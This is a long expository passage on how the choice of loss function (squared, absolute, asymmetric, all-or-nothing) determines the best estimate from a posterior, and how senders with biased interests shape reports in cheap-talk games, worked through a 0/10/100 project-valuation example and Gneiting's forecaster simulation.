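# Squared-error loss, the posterior mean and strategic reporting

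## What does the receiver have to estimate, and what does each side want?

Squared-error loss is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between an estimate and the true value. Someone who faces this penalty without knowing the true value minimizes the expected penalty by choosing the posterior mean, which is the expected value of the quantity given everything they have learned. Some of that information may come from another person's report. The reporter can often foresee how the estimator will use the report, and may want a different estimate. Choosing a report with that foresight is called strategic reporting. The subject belongs partly to statistics and partly to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

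### The parts of the problem

The unknown quantity is the *state*, written θ. A *sender* knows θ, or has some evidence about it, and sends a *message*, m, which may be a number, a sentence or a file of documents. A *receiver* reads m but cannot see θ, and picks a number a, the *estimate*. The receiver's loss depends on both a and θ.

θ need not be something one could measure with an instrument. In a 2025 game-theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender is an adviser, the receiver is a busy decision maker, and the professor suggests reading the state as the decision that the receiver would make if fully informed. The right interest rate may depend on a great many facts about the economy, but all that matters for the receiver's loss is the one number they add up to. On this reading the same model covers a forecast of next year's sales and a choice of military budget.

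A *loss function* is the formula that turns an estimate a and a state θ into a loss. Squared-error loss is (a − θ)², so an error of 3 gives a loss of 9 and an error of 6 gives a loss of 36. Absolute-error loss is |a − θ|, so the same errors give losses of 3 and 6. The receiver has to choose an estimate before learning θ, and so can only compare *expected losses*. An estimate's expected loss is the sum of its losses in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state.

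The *prior* is the receiver's probability distribution for the state before reading the message, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to the posterior.

### A project worth 0, 10 or 100

Suppose the receiver has to estimate the value of a project. Under the prior, it is worth 0 with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.3, and 100 with probability 0.3.

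Now let the message be the result of a technical trial. A project worth 100 always passes, a project worth 10 passes one time in three, and a worthless one passes one time in four. Of a hundred such projects, 40 are worthless and 10 of those pass; 30 are worth 10 and 10 of those pass; 30 are worth 100 and all of them pass. That makes 50 passes, 30 of them by projects worth 100. A receiver who learns of a pass should therefore raise the probability of 100 from 0.3 to 30/50, or 0.6, and should give 0 and 10 a probability of 0.2 each. In symbols,

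P(θ | m) = P(m | θ) × P(θ) / P(m),

which for θ = 100 is 1 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The posterior mean, written E[θ|m], is 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 62.

Besides the prior, the calculation needs to include how likely the message is in each state. Engineers can find this out for a trial. When a person chooses the message, its likelihood depends on what that person wants, so the estimate has to take their strategy into account.

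Before any message arrives, what is the best estimate of the project's value? The mean is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 33. The median, the value with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it, is 10. The most likely single value is 0. All three have some claim to be "the" estimate, and they are far apart. The expected losses do not settle the matter until someone picks a column:

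| Estimate | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of missing the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,030 | 33 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2,470 | 31 | 0.7 |
| 33 | 1,941 | 40.2 | 1 |

Of these three estimates, 33 has the lowest expected squared error, although the project will certainly not be worth 33. The estimate with the lowest expected absolute error is 10, and 33 has the highest. A receiver who cares only about being exactly right should say 0.

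The choice of error measure can change which forecaster scores best, and not only in toy examples. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scored three forecasters on it. A "statistician" knew the process behind the series and each day forecast its true expected value. An "optimist" forecast 5 every day, and a "pessimist" 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, the optimist won. Had the statistician known that absolute error would count, the same knowledge of the process would have given the best forecast for that measure, about 0.455 times the expected value, and lowered the average absolute error to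 0.86.

The usual request for a "best prediction" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a loss. Gneiting quotes a complaint by Engelberg, Manski and Williams that forecasters get this request "without definition of the word 'best'", and that some may answer with a mean, others with a median or a mode. In the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*, Gneiting counted 63 papers that scored forecasts, of which 58 used squared error. But in a 1995 survey of businesses, 10% of respondents used squared error and 52% used the error as a percentage of the outcome. A reader who doesn't know which loss the forecaster had in mind can't be sure whether the forecast is a mean, a median or something else.

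### What the sender wants

In the project example, the receiver loses the square of the error, so they would estimate 33 if they had only the prior. We assume the sender knows the project's value exactly, but the sender could be any of three people with different aims.

An in-house analyst wants the estimate to be accurate. The analyst has the same loss as the receiver, (a − θ)², and so would like the receiver to know everything.

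A department head wants the estimate to exceed the project's value by a fixed amount b, called the *bias*. Perhaps the department's budget is set in line with the estimate, and its head thinks all budgets are a little too small. The department head's loss is (a − θ − b)². With b = 20, the ideal estimates are 20 for a worthless project, 30 for a project worth 10, and 120 for a project worth 100. The department head knows the project's value exactly, so this bias is not an error of judgement.

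A vendor sells the project at a price set by the receiver's estimate, so the vendor wants that estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the project's true value.

The department head and the vendor both have a reason to exaggerate, but only the department head's preferred estimate depends on the project's value. If a project is worth 0, the vendor would rather the receiver estimate 100 than 0. The department head wants an estimate of 20. An estimate of 0 misses that by 20 and an estimate of 100 misses it by 80, so the department head prefers the true value to the large exaggeration. A sender with a fixed bias, like the department head, wants higher estimates for better projects, as the receiver does. In the MIT lecture, an adviser and an official can agree that a weaker economy calls for a larger cut in interest rates and disagree only about how large. This shared preference makes some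 communication possible even when the sender can say anything without penalty. The vendor and the receiver have no such shared preference. The lecture's example of this case is a firm that asks job applicants whether they are good employees, and all of them say yes.

### What the receiver makes of the report

A naive receiver takes reports at face value, so if the report is 100, the estimate is 100. This works perfectly when the analyst is the sender. But the department head will report θ + 20 for a project worth θ, and the naive receiver will overestimate by 20 every time, at a loss of 400. Such a report need not sound biased. As the professor in the MIT lecture remarks, an adviser who favours intervention says that this particular conflict is very serious rather than admitting to being an interventionist.

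The vendor says "100" whatever the truth is. A naive receiver, who believes the vendor, has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 8,100 = 6,430. If the receiver ignored the vendor and named 33, the expected squared error would be only 1,941.

A sophisticated receiver considers how likely this sender would be to send the message in each state, and uses those probabilities in Bayes' rule, as with the pass rates for the technical trial. The analyst says "100" only when the project is worth 100, so the posterior puts all its weight on that value and the estimate rises from 33 to 100. The vendor says "100" in every state, so the posterior equals the prior and the estimate stays at 33.

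The department head's reports are harder to interpret. A receiver who knows that b is 20 might subtract 20 from every report, which is the correct response to a sender who adds 20. But a department head who expects the subtraction will add 40, and a receiver who expects that will subtract 40. Game theorists use the concepts of best response and equilibrium to describe where this could settle. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the lowest expected loss, given what the others do and what the player believes. A strategy is a full rule for which message the sender sends in each state, or which estimate the receiver makes after each message. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies that are best responses to each other, together with beliefs that follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule.

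The vendor's case has a simple equilibrium in which the vendor always says "100" and the receiver answers every message with 33. The vendor cannot gain by changing the message, because the estimate stays the same. The message carries no information, so the receiver's best estimate is still 33. Bayes' rule gives no answer for messages the vendor never sends, because it would require dividing by zero, but it is enough to assume that the receiver would keep the prior after those too. Honest reports that the receiver believes are not an equilibrium with this vendor, because a vendor with a worthless project would say "100".

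All of this assumes that the receiver knows what the sender wants. The MIT lecture also assumes that the bias is common knowledge, though the professor says a richer model could make the receiver unsure of it. That uncertainty must be very common in practice, and a receiver who is wrong about the sender's motives can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still get a poor estimate.

### Where the two strands come from

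The estimation side of the subject grew out of astronomy and the measurement of the earth, where observers had to reduce several discordant readings of one quantity to a single figure. Absolute error came first, when Boscovich proposed in 1757 to fit a line to observations by minimising the sum of the absolute deviations from it. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes Laplace's memoir as the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, which is reasoning from observations back to the unknown quantity behind them. Laplace considered two candidates there for the best mean: the value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the value with the smallest expected absolute error. He showed that both are the posterior median. Decades later, in *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, he still told readers who had their observations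 in hand to use the value that divides the area under the probability curve in half.

Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, and a famous dispute followed over whether Gauss had it first. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, argued that Gauss probably did, but had failed to communicate it to his contemporaries. According to *The Method of Least Squares*, an annotated guide to the original papers, Gauss in 1823 assumed that the importance of an error grows as its square, and critics accused him of begging the question. Sheynin (2014), in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, reports that Gauss called the quadratic the simplest measure of its type and mentioned other advantages without specifying them. Squared error thus began as a convenient choice, and anyone who uses it still has to check whether the losses in their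 case grow as the square of the error.

In the early 1980s, economists modelled what happens when evidence comes from someone with a stake in the estimate. The standard reference is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both of them do. In the quadratic-loss version that students now learn, the receiver still minimises an expected squared error, as Gauss did, but the sender may want the estimate to be wrong.

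## Why does squared-error loss make the posterior mean the best estimate?

In the project example, an estimate of 33 had a lower expected squared error than 0 or 10. Two short proofs show that no other number gives a lower expected squared error than 33. One splits the error into two parts, which also shows exactly how much a wrong estimate adds to the expected squared error. The other uses a derivative.

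### Two proofs

Write μ for the posterior mean, E[θ|m]. For any estimate a,

θ − a = (θ − μ) + (μ − a),

and squaring both sides gives

(θ − a)² = (θ − μ)² + 2(μ − a)(θ − μ) + (μ − a)².

Now take the expected value of each term under the posterior. The expected value of (θ − μ)² is the posterior variance, Var(θ|m). The term (μ − a)² does not contain θ, so it stays as it is. The cross term vanishes. Once the receiver has read m and picked a, 2(μ − a) is a fixed number, and the expected value of θ − μ is E[θ|m] − μ, which is zero. In the example with no message, the deviations from 33 are −33, −23 and 67, and they cancel: 0.4 × (−33) + 0.3 × (−23) + 0.3 × 67 = 0. This leaves

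E[(θ − a)² | m] = Var(θ|m) + (a − E[θ|m])².

The receiver cannot change the variance, which is the loss that remains even with the best estimate. The squared gap is zero when a equals the posterior mean and positive otherwise, so the posterior mean is the only best estimate. Missing it by d, in either direction, adds exactly d² to the expected loss. In the example, the posterior mean is 33, where the expected loss equals the variance, 1,941. An estimate of 10 misses by 23, so its expected loss is 1,941 + 529 = 2,470. Smaller misses add much less. An estimate of 43 adds 100, about 5% of the unavoidable loss. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, call the unavoidable part the Bayes risk and the added part the excess risk.

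For the derivative proof, which also appears in MIT's *Bayes Estimation* (2013), a handout for a statistics course, expand the square without bringing in μ:

E[(θ − a)² | m] = E[θ²|m] − 2a E[θ|m] + a².

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to a is 2(a − E[θ|m]). This is negative when a is below the posterior mean and positive when a is above it, so the expected loss is smallest when a equals the posterior mean.

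The derivative also helps explain why the best estimate is the mean rather than another central value. Each state pulls the estimate towards itself with a force equal to its probability times its distance from the estimate. At an estimate of 10, the state in which the project is worth 100 pulls upwards with a force of 0.3 × 90 = 27, and the state in which it is worthless pulls downwards with a force of 0.4 × 10 = 4. At 33, the upward and downward forces are both 20.1. Under absolute error, each state's force would depend only on its probability, and the forces would balance at the median.

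### Choosing a rule before the message arrives

So far the receiver has picked a number after reading the message. The receiver could also choose a rule in advance that gives an estimate for every possible message, and judge the rule by its average loss. Both approaches lead to the same estimates.

Take the technical trial, which half of all projects pass. After a pass the posterior mean is 62 and the posterior variance is 2,176. Of the 50 projects in a hundred that fail, 30 are worthless and 20 are worth 10, so after a fail the posterior mean is 4 and the variance is 24. A rule that answers a pass with x and a fail with y has an expected loss of

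½ [2,176 + (x − 62)²] + ½ [24 + (y − 4)²] = 1,100 + ½(x − 62)² + ½(y − 4)².

The choice of x does not affect the term containing y, so the receiver can treat each message separately, and the best rule is 62 after a pass and 4 after a fail. The remaining loss of 1,100 is the *residual variance*, the average of the posterior variances. Ignoring the trial and always saying 33 is the rule x = y = 33, which has a loss of 1,941, so using the trial reduces the loss by 841. A pass leaves the receiver less certain than before, raising the variance from 1,941 to 2,176. But the average variance over both results cannot exceed 1,941, because the receiver could always ignore the message.

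In *Bayes estimators*, Hoff (2013) proves the general version for any loss that is never negative. A rule that minimises the expected loss after each message also minimises it before any message. Conversely, if some rule has a finite expected loss, then any rule that is best before any message must also be best after each message, except perhaps for messages that have probability zero. Hoff illustrates the exception with a success probability that is either 0 or 1. A series of trials must then give all successes or all failures, so a rule can assign any estimate to a mixed result without changing its expected loss. The messages that the vendor never sends in equilibrium also have probability zero, so minimising the average loss does not restrict how the receiver would respond to them.

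The argument also assumes that the likelihood of each message is fixed. But a human sender might report differently if the receiver announced a different rule, and the losses after each message would then depend on the rule.

The posterior mean is right on average for each message but not for each state. A project worth 100 always passes the trial, and the receiver always estimates 62. If the owner can offer only the trial result, the estimate is too low every time, although the receiver has made no mistake. A worthless project gets 62 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 18.5. Statisticians call an estimator unbiased if its average equals the truth in every state, which is unrelated to the sender's bias b. Both Hoff and MIT prove that, under squared error, a posterior mean can be unbiased only if it never makes an error.

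### Several quantities at once

Suppose the receiver must estimate a project's cost and its completion time together. Now θ and a are vectors, and a natural loss is (θ − a)ᵀW(θ − a), where W is a fixed symmetric matrix that sets how much each error counts and how errors interact. If W is positive definite, meaning that every non-zero error has a positive loss, the same split works:

E[(θ − a)ᵀW(θ − a) | m] = E[(θ − μ)ᵀW(θ − μ) | m] + (μ − a)ᵀW(μ − a).

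The cross term is again zero, because each component of θ − μ has an expected value of zero. The best estimate is therefore the vector of posterior means, whatever the weights, as long as W does not depend on the state. The weights change only the size of the loss, so a receiver who cares ten times as much about cost as about time reports the same two numbers as one who cares about both equally.

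### Which other losses lead to the mean?

Squared error is one member of a larger family. Take any convex function φ, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, and draw the tangent to the graph at the estimate a. Let the loss be the height of the graph above this tangent at the true state:

L(a, θ) = φ(θ) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(θ − a).

This is a *Bregman loss*. With φ(x) = x² it is exactly (θ − a)². For other choices of φ, the expected loss still splits in two:

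E[L(a, θ) | m] = E[L(μ, θ) | m] + L(a, μ).

The expected loss at a minus the expected loss at μ is φ(μ) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(μ − a), because the terms in φ(θ) cancel. This difference is L(a, μ). It is never negative, since a convex graph never lies below its tangent, and it is zero at a = μ, so the mean is a best estimate. If φ is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches, the mean is the only best estimate.

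One example that is not quadratic comes from φ(x) = x log x − x, with natural logarithms. The loss is θ log(θ/a) − θ + a, and for a worthless project it is simply a. Here it is next to squared error in the project example:

| Estimate | Expected squared error | Expected value of θ log(θ/a) − θ + a |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,470 | 46.1 |
| 33 | 1,941 | 29.7 |
| 56 | 2,470 | 35.2 |

Estimates of 10 and 56 both miss the mean of 33 by 23, so they are equally bad under squared error. Under the logarithmic loss, the estimate of 10 adds 16.4 to the minimum expected loss, while 56 adds only 5.5. The receiver still does best by estimating 33 rather than something higher, because the derivative of this loss with respect to a is (a − θ)/a. This is the error multiplied by 1/a, which is the same for every state. The expected derivative is therefore zero when a equals the mean, as it is under squared error.

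Savage proved in 1971 that no loss outside this family always leads to the mean, given some mild conditions. The loss must be zero for a perfect estimate and must vary smoothly with the estimate. Gneiting gives a derivation that considers only two states at a time. Suppose the state is either y or z, with probabilities that make the mean exactly a. The errors a − y and a − z, weighted by their probabilities, then sum to zero. If a is also the best estimate, the slopes of the loss in the two states, weighted the same way, must also sum to zero. So the ratio of slope to error must be the same for y and z. Repeating this for every such pair shows that the slope has the form h(a)(a − θ), where h depends only on the estimate. Integrating the slope from θ to a then gives a Bregman loss with φ″ = h.

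*On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (Banerjee, Guo and Wang, 2005) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the conditional mean to be the best estimate when the estimator first observes something related to the unknown quantity, as the receiver does here.

Savage also showed that, apart from a constant multiple, squared error is the only Bregman loss that depends on the error θ − a alone. So if a receiver's penalty depends only on the error, the mean is the best estimate for every posterior only when the penalty is a multiple of squared error. With the fourth power of the error, for instance, the best estimate of the project's value would be about 45 rather than the posterior mean.

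### Where the result stops

Minimising expected squared error can fail to single out an estimate if the variance is infinite. Suppose the chance that θ exceeds t is t^(−1.5) for every t above 1. The mean is 3, but very large values are common enough to make the variance infinite, so estimates of 3 and 3,000 both have infinite expected loss. The receiver can still compare them by averaging the difference between their losses in each state. For an estimate a and the mean μ, the average of a's loss minus μ's loss is (a − μ)², which is finite. This comparison goes beyond minimising expected loss in the ordinary sense.

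The result also depends on errors of the same size counting equally in every state. If the loss is w(θ)(θ − a)², with a positive weight w(θ), setting the derivative to zero gives

a = E[w(θ)θ | m] / E[w(θ) | m].

If errors count more in some states than in others, the best estimate is the mean the receiver would have after multiplying each state's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, if errors on projects worth 100 count three times as much as other errors, the best estimate with no message rises from 33 to 93/1.6, or about 58.

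Percentage errors introduce such weights implicitly. Suppose the receiver learns only that the project is not worthless, so that 10 and 100 are equally likely and the mean is 55. If the loss is the square of the percentage error, measured relative to the true value, the weight is 1/θ² and the best estimate is 10.9. If the percentage error is measured relative to the estimate instead, the best estimate is E[θ²|m]/E[θ|m], a formula that Gneiting also gives, and it comes to 91.8. The two estimates are very different, although people could easily describe both penalties in the same words.

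Sometimes the receiver can choose only from certain values. A committee, for example, may have to place the project in one of three categories, with values 0, 10 and 100. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) point out that the split holds for any set of permitted choices, so the best choice is the permitted value nearest the posterior mean. With no message, the mean is 33 and the nearest value is 10, which is 23 away. After a pass, the mean is 62 and the nearest value is 100, which is 38 away, while 10 is 52 away. A small change in the posterior mean can therefore leave the choice unchanged or move it a long way. When there are several quantities, the matrix W does matter here, because it determines which permitted vector is nearest.

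Finally, the receiver must know which quantity to estimate. The best estimate of a function g(θ) is E[g(θ)|m], which usually differs from g(E[θ|m]). In the project example, the best estimate of θ is 33, but the best estimate of θ² is 3,030, which exceeds 33² = 1,089 by the variance, 1,941. The two are equal for straight-line conversions, such as euros to dollars at a fixed rate, but usually not for logarithms, squares or ratios. A receiver who gets an estimate of a growth rate therefore can't work out the best estimate of next decade's sales from that estimate alone.

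### Why economists assume squared error

Many economic choices do not look like estimation at all. Suppose the receiver chooses the scale x of an investment, which yields θx and costs x²/2. The payoff can also take the form

θx − x²/2 = θ²/2 − (θ − x)²/2.

The receiver has no control over θ²/2, so maximising the expected payoff means minimising the expected squared error (θ − x)². The best scale is E[θ|m]. In a model like this, a sender who wants to predict the investment needs to work out only the mean of the receiver's posterior.

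Economists call the general property *certainty equivalence*, meaning that the decision maker acts as if each uncertain quantity were certain to equal its expected value. It came out of practical planning work. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute* describes how Herbert Simon and colleagues worked on production plans for a Pittsburgh paint factory in the 1950s. Future demand was uncertain, and a manager had to be able to update the plan each month with a few minutes' calculation. If costs were quadratic, the manager needed only a forecast of expected sales, not the full probability distribution.

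The team defended the assumption partly because a U-shaped cost curve seemed a fair description of the factory, where too much stock led to storage costs and too little led to delays and back orders. They also acknowledged its convenience, writing that their cost function "buys a great deal in the way of simplicity" for a small loss of accuracy. They compared their rule with six years of the factory's actual decisions and concluded that it would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. They also found that using the rule with costs overestimated by 100%, or underestimated by half, would have raised total costs by only 11%. This is good evidence that a quadratic approximation can be useful in a factory with roughly U-shaped costs, but weak evidence about cases where one rare error would be ruinous.

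Simon proved in 1956 that the shortcut of replacing uncertain quantities with their means is exact for a plan over many periods when the objective is quadratic. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions a policy maker's best first action is the same as it would be if every uncertain element equaled its mean. The claim covers only the first action because later ones can respond to new information.

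*"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) states the assumptions as a quadratic objective, linear laws of motion and normally distributed shocks. The decision maker can then find the best action as if the future were known, and replace the unknown future values with their best forecasts. More uncertainty makes the decision maker worse off but doesn't change the rule, just as a larger posterior variance raises the receiver's loss but leaves the best estimate at the mean. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically by raising the standard deviation of the shocks from 0 to 3. The decision rule stays the same, while the loss from uncertainty grows with the variance.

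This separation made quadratic models very attractive for studying how people form expectations. Hansen and Sargent note that two of the three examples in Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of policy evaluation had this property. But a household with a quadratic objective does not save more when its future income becomes riskier if its expected income stays the same, so economists who want to explain such precautionary saving have to drop the quadratic form. Squared error has a similar advantage and limitation in models of strategic reporting. It reduces the receiver's response to a single number, but it excludes receivers who would choose a more cautious estimate when the evidence is poor.

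### Competing buyers

Competition between buyers can set a price equal to the posterior mean without any penalty for squared errors. Suppose at least two buyers bid for the project, and all of them have read the same message and care only about expected profit. A buyer who pays p has an expected profit of E[θ|m] − p. If the highest bid is below E[θ|m], a rival can profit by bidding slightly more. If it is above E[θ|m], the winner loses money on average. The price therefore settles at the posterior mean, which is 62 after a pass and 4 after a fail.

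This gives the vendor's situation a more natural basis, since the vendor sells the project at a price equal to the receiver's estimate. But a single buyer could offer less. Buyers who dislike risk would pay less than the mean, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the value is. If the buyers had different private information, winning would be a sign that the others thought less of the project, and each bidder would have to allow for that.

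Mistakes and information also affect competing buyers differently from a squared-error receiver. A buyer who wins with a bid 10 above the posterior mean loses 10 on average, while the same error adds 100 to a squared-error receiver's expected loss. The technical trial lowers the squared-error receiver's expected loss by 841, but competing buyers who all see the result expect zero profit whether or not the trial is run. A vendor who cares only about the price still has no reason to treat the two kinds of receiver differently, because both respond to a given posterior with the same number.

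## What would the receiver choose under absolute error or another loss?

If the receiver's loss is the size of the error rather than its square, the best estimate is the posterior median. In the project example with no message, the estimate falls from the mean of 33 to the median of 10. Under other losses, the best estimate is some other feature of the posterior, so a sender who wants to influence the estimate needs to know which loss the receiver faces.

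### Absolute error and the median

Suppose the receiver raises an estimate a by an amount ε, small enough that no state lies between the old estimate and the new one. If the project is worth a or less, the error grows by ε. If it is worth more, the error shrinks by ε. The expected loss therefore changes by

ε × [P(θ ≤ a) − P(θ > a)].

For an estimate between 0 and 10, the probability below the estimate is 0.4 and the probability above it is 0.6, so each extra unit lowers the expected loss by 0.2. The loss falls from 33 at an estimate of 0 to 31 at an estimate of 10. Beyond 10, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so each extra unit adds 0.4, and the loss rises to 40.2 at an estimate of 33.

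A proof that Giles uses in econometrics classes compares the median, m, with another estimate, a. If a is above m, choosing a instead of m adds exactly a − m to the error in every state at or below m, and reduces the error by at most a − m in every state above m. At least half the probability lies at or below m, so switching from m to a cannot lower the expected loss. The same argument works in reverse for estimates below m.

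Under squared error, an estimate that misses the posterior mean by d adds d² to the expected loss, whether it is too high or too low. Under absolute error, the increase depends on how much probability lies on each side of the estimate. In the example, an estimate 10 below the median adds 2 to the expected loss, and one 10 above it adds 4.

The median may not be unique. If the receiver learns only that the project is not worthless, values of 10 and 100 are equally likely, and every estimate from 10 to 100 has an expected absolute error of 45. Only 55 minimizes expected squared error. A model with an absolute-error receiver therefore needs a rule for how the receiver breaks ties.

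The technical trial changes the receiver's estimate more under absolute error than under squared error. After a pass, the probability of 100 is 0.6, so the receiver chooses the median, 100. After a fail, the probability of 0 is 0.6, so the median is 0. The squared-error estimates were 62 and 4.

### Unequal penalties

Errors in one direction often cost more than errors in the other. A shop that orders too little loses sales, while one that orders too much pays for storage. Let each unit of underestimate cost u and each unit of overestimate cost o. Raising the estimate slightly now costs o × P(θ ≤ a) and saves u × P(θ > a) per unit. These balance when

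P(θ ≤ a) = u / (u + o).

The best estimate is a *quantile*. The α-quantile is the lowest value with probability at least α at or below it, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. If underestimates are penalized four times as heavily as overestimates, the receiver should choose the 0.8-quantile, which is 100 in the project example. The expected loss is 67 for an estimate of 100 and 112 for an estimate of 10. The receiver therefore says 100 while believing that the project is probably worth 10 or less, and an observer who didn't know the penalties might mistake this for gullibility.

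With only three possible values, the best estimate changes in jumps. It is 10 when u is between two-thirds and seven-thirds of o, 0 when u is below that range, and 100 when u is above it. Squaring the errors before weighting them makes the estimate change more smoothly. If squared underestimates count four times as much as squared overestimates, the best estimate is about 64.7, which statisticians call an expectile.

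Many other losses also lead to a quantile, and a yes-or-no decision helps to show why. Suppose the receiver will fund the project if the estimate exceeds a threshold t. Turning down a project worth more than t incurs a loss of α, and funding one worth t or less incurs a loss of 1 − α. Funding has the lower expected loss when (1 − α)P(θ ≤ t) < αP(θ > t), which simplifies to P(θ ≤ t) < α and holds exactly when t is below the α-quantile. An estimate equal to the α-quantile therefore minimizes expected loss at every threshold. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) describes the same penalty for weather warnings, where the mistakes are a missed event and a false alarm.

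Adding up these penalties over many thresholds, with more weight on the thresholds that matter more, gives the general form:

L(a, θ) = α[g(θ) − g(a)] if a < θ, and (1 − α)[g(a) − g(θ)] if a ≥ θ.

Here g is an increasing function, and its increase between two values is the total weight on the thresholds between them. With g(x) = x, the loss is proportional to the size of the error, at one rate for underestimates and another for overestimates. For positive quantities, with α = ½ and g(x) = log x, the loss depends on the ratio of the estimate to the truth, and the best estimate is still the median. As Gneiting recounts, Thomson and Saerens proved that, under smoothness conditions like those for Savage's result on Bregman losses and the mean, no other loss always makes the α-quantile the best estimate.

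A change of scale preserves quantiles better than means. The absolute-error receiver's best estimate of θ² is 100, the square of 10, whereas the mean of θ² is not the square of the mean of θ. But the quantile of a total is generally not the sum of the individual quantiles. For two independent projects like the one in the example, each median is 10, yet the median of their total value is 100, because the total is 20 or less with probability 0.49 and the next possible total is 100. The mean of the total is 66, the sum of the two means. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, measured the effect in forecasts of Australian domestic tourism by comparing the sum of regional 95th percentiles with the 95th percentile of the national total. The median gap was about 1.6 times the width of the national 90% prediction interval.

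### When only an exact hit counts

Under all-or-nothing loss, the receiver loses 1 if the estimate is wrong and nothing if it is exactly right. The expected loss is the probability that the estimate is wrong, so the best estimate is the *mode*, the most likely value, which is 0 in the example.

Here, a near miss incurs the same loss as a distant one. An estimate of 5 is closer to the mode than 10 is, but 5 is certain to miss, while 10 misses with probability 0.7. When the best estimate is the mean or the median, moving towards it from one side does not raise the expected loss. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, call this property order-sensitivity and cite the mode as an exception.

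If the state is continuous, every exact value usually has probability zero, so all estimates are equally bad. The usual fix is to count errors up to some tolerance as zero. The best estimate is then the midpoint of the most probable interval that is twice as wide as the tolerance. This estimate can depend heavily on the tolerance. In the project example, a tolerance of 5 makes 5 the best estimate, because it is within 5 of both possible values, 0 and 10.

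### What a sender can move

Suppose the project's best outcome is worth 1,000 instead of 100, with the same probability of 0.3. The mean rises from 33 to 303, but the median stays at 10. Changing one possible value moves the mean by the size of the change times that value's probability. It moves the median only if the value crosses the middle of the distribution.

If the original values stay the same but 0.11 of probability moves from 10 to 0, the mean falls only slightly, from 33 to 31.9. The median drops from 10 to 0 because 0 now has a probability of 0.51.

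A vendor facing a squared-error receiver can therefore gain from making a remote possibility look more likely. Suppose the receiver shifts 0.01 of probability from the project being worth 0 to it being worth 10,000. The mean rises by 100, to 133, while the median stays at 10. Claims about remote possibilities are also hard to refute, because it takes many similar projects to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

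To change an absolute-error receiver's estimate, the vendor needs to shift probability across the median. A pass in the technical trial does this and raises the estimate from 10 to 100. If 10 and 100 are almost equally likely, even a tiny shift can move the estimate by 90. On a continuous scale, the estimate usually moves less. Moving a small probability δ across the median shifts the median by about δ divided by the probability density there, so it is hard to move when the receiver thinks values near it are very likely. Neither the absolute-error nor the squared-error receiver is safer in general, and a receiver who understands the vendor's motives will discount its claims under either loss.

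The median can also hide information. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) examines rain forecasts from general-purpose forecasting models. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days. On a scaled version of absolute error, one model scored 0.6398, the same score as a forecast of no rain. A model could distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 40% chance and score no better for it, because the median is zero in both cases.

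### Why the pessimist won

A median far below the mean also explains why the pessimist beat the statistician on absolute error in Gneiting's simulation. Each day's asset value was the square of a normally distributed variable with mean zero and variance σ². That variance equalled 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the previous day's asset value, which gives it a long-run average of 1. The statistician forecast σ², the mean of that day's asset value.

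Besides the three forecasters, Gneiting scored the best possible forecast for each of four error measures:

| Error measure | Statistician | Optimist (always 5) | Pessimist (always 0.05) | Best forecast for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 | 5.07 |
| Absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Absolute error divided by outcome | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 | 1.00 |
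| Absolute error divided by forecast | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 | 0.75 |

The square of a normal variable is usually small and occasionally very large. It falls below its mean about 68% of the time, so the statistician's forecast was well above the median, 0.455σ². Forecasting zero every day would give an average absolute error equal to the average asset value, about 1. The statistician's forecasts were so far above the median that their average error was only slightly lower than this. The pessimist's forecasts were usually much too low, but they were slightly above zero, which was enough to bring their average error 0.01 below the statistician's.

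One of the other two measures divides the error by the outcome. This produces enormous errors on days when the asset value is close to zero, so the best forecast is as close to zero as the rules allow. Gneiting used 0.0000000001. The other measure divides the error by the forecast, which penalises low forecasts heavily. The best forecast is then 2.366σ², which favours the optimist. The statistician had the best information throughout but reported the mean, which among these measures is the best forecast only under squared error.

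### Features that no loss can lead to

Statisticians call a feature of a distribution *elicitable* if some loss makes it the unique best estimate for every distribution in a given class. Under mild conditions, the mean is elicitable, and so are the median and other quantiles when they are unique.

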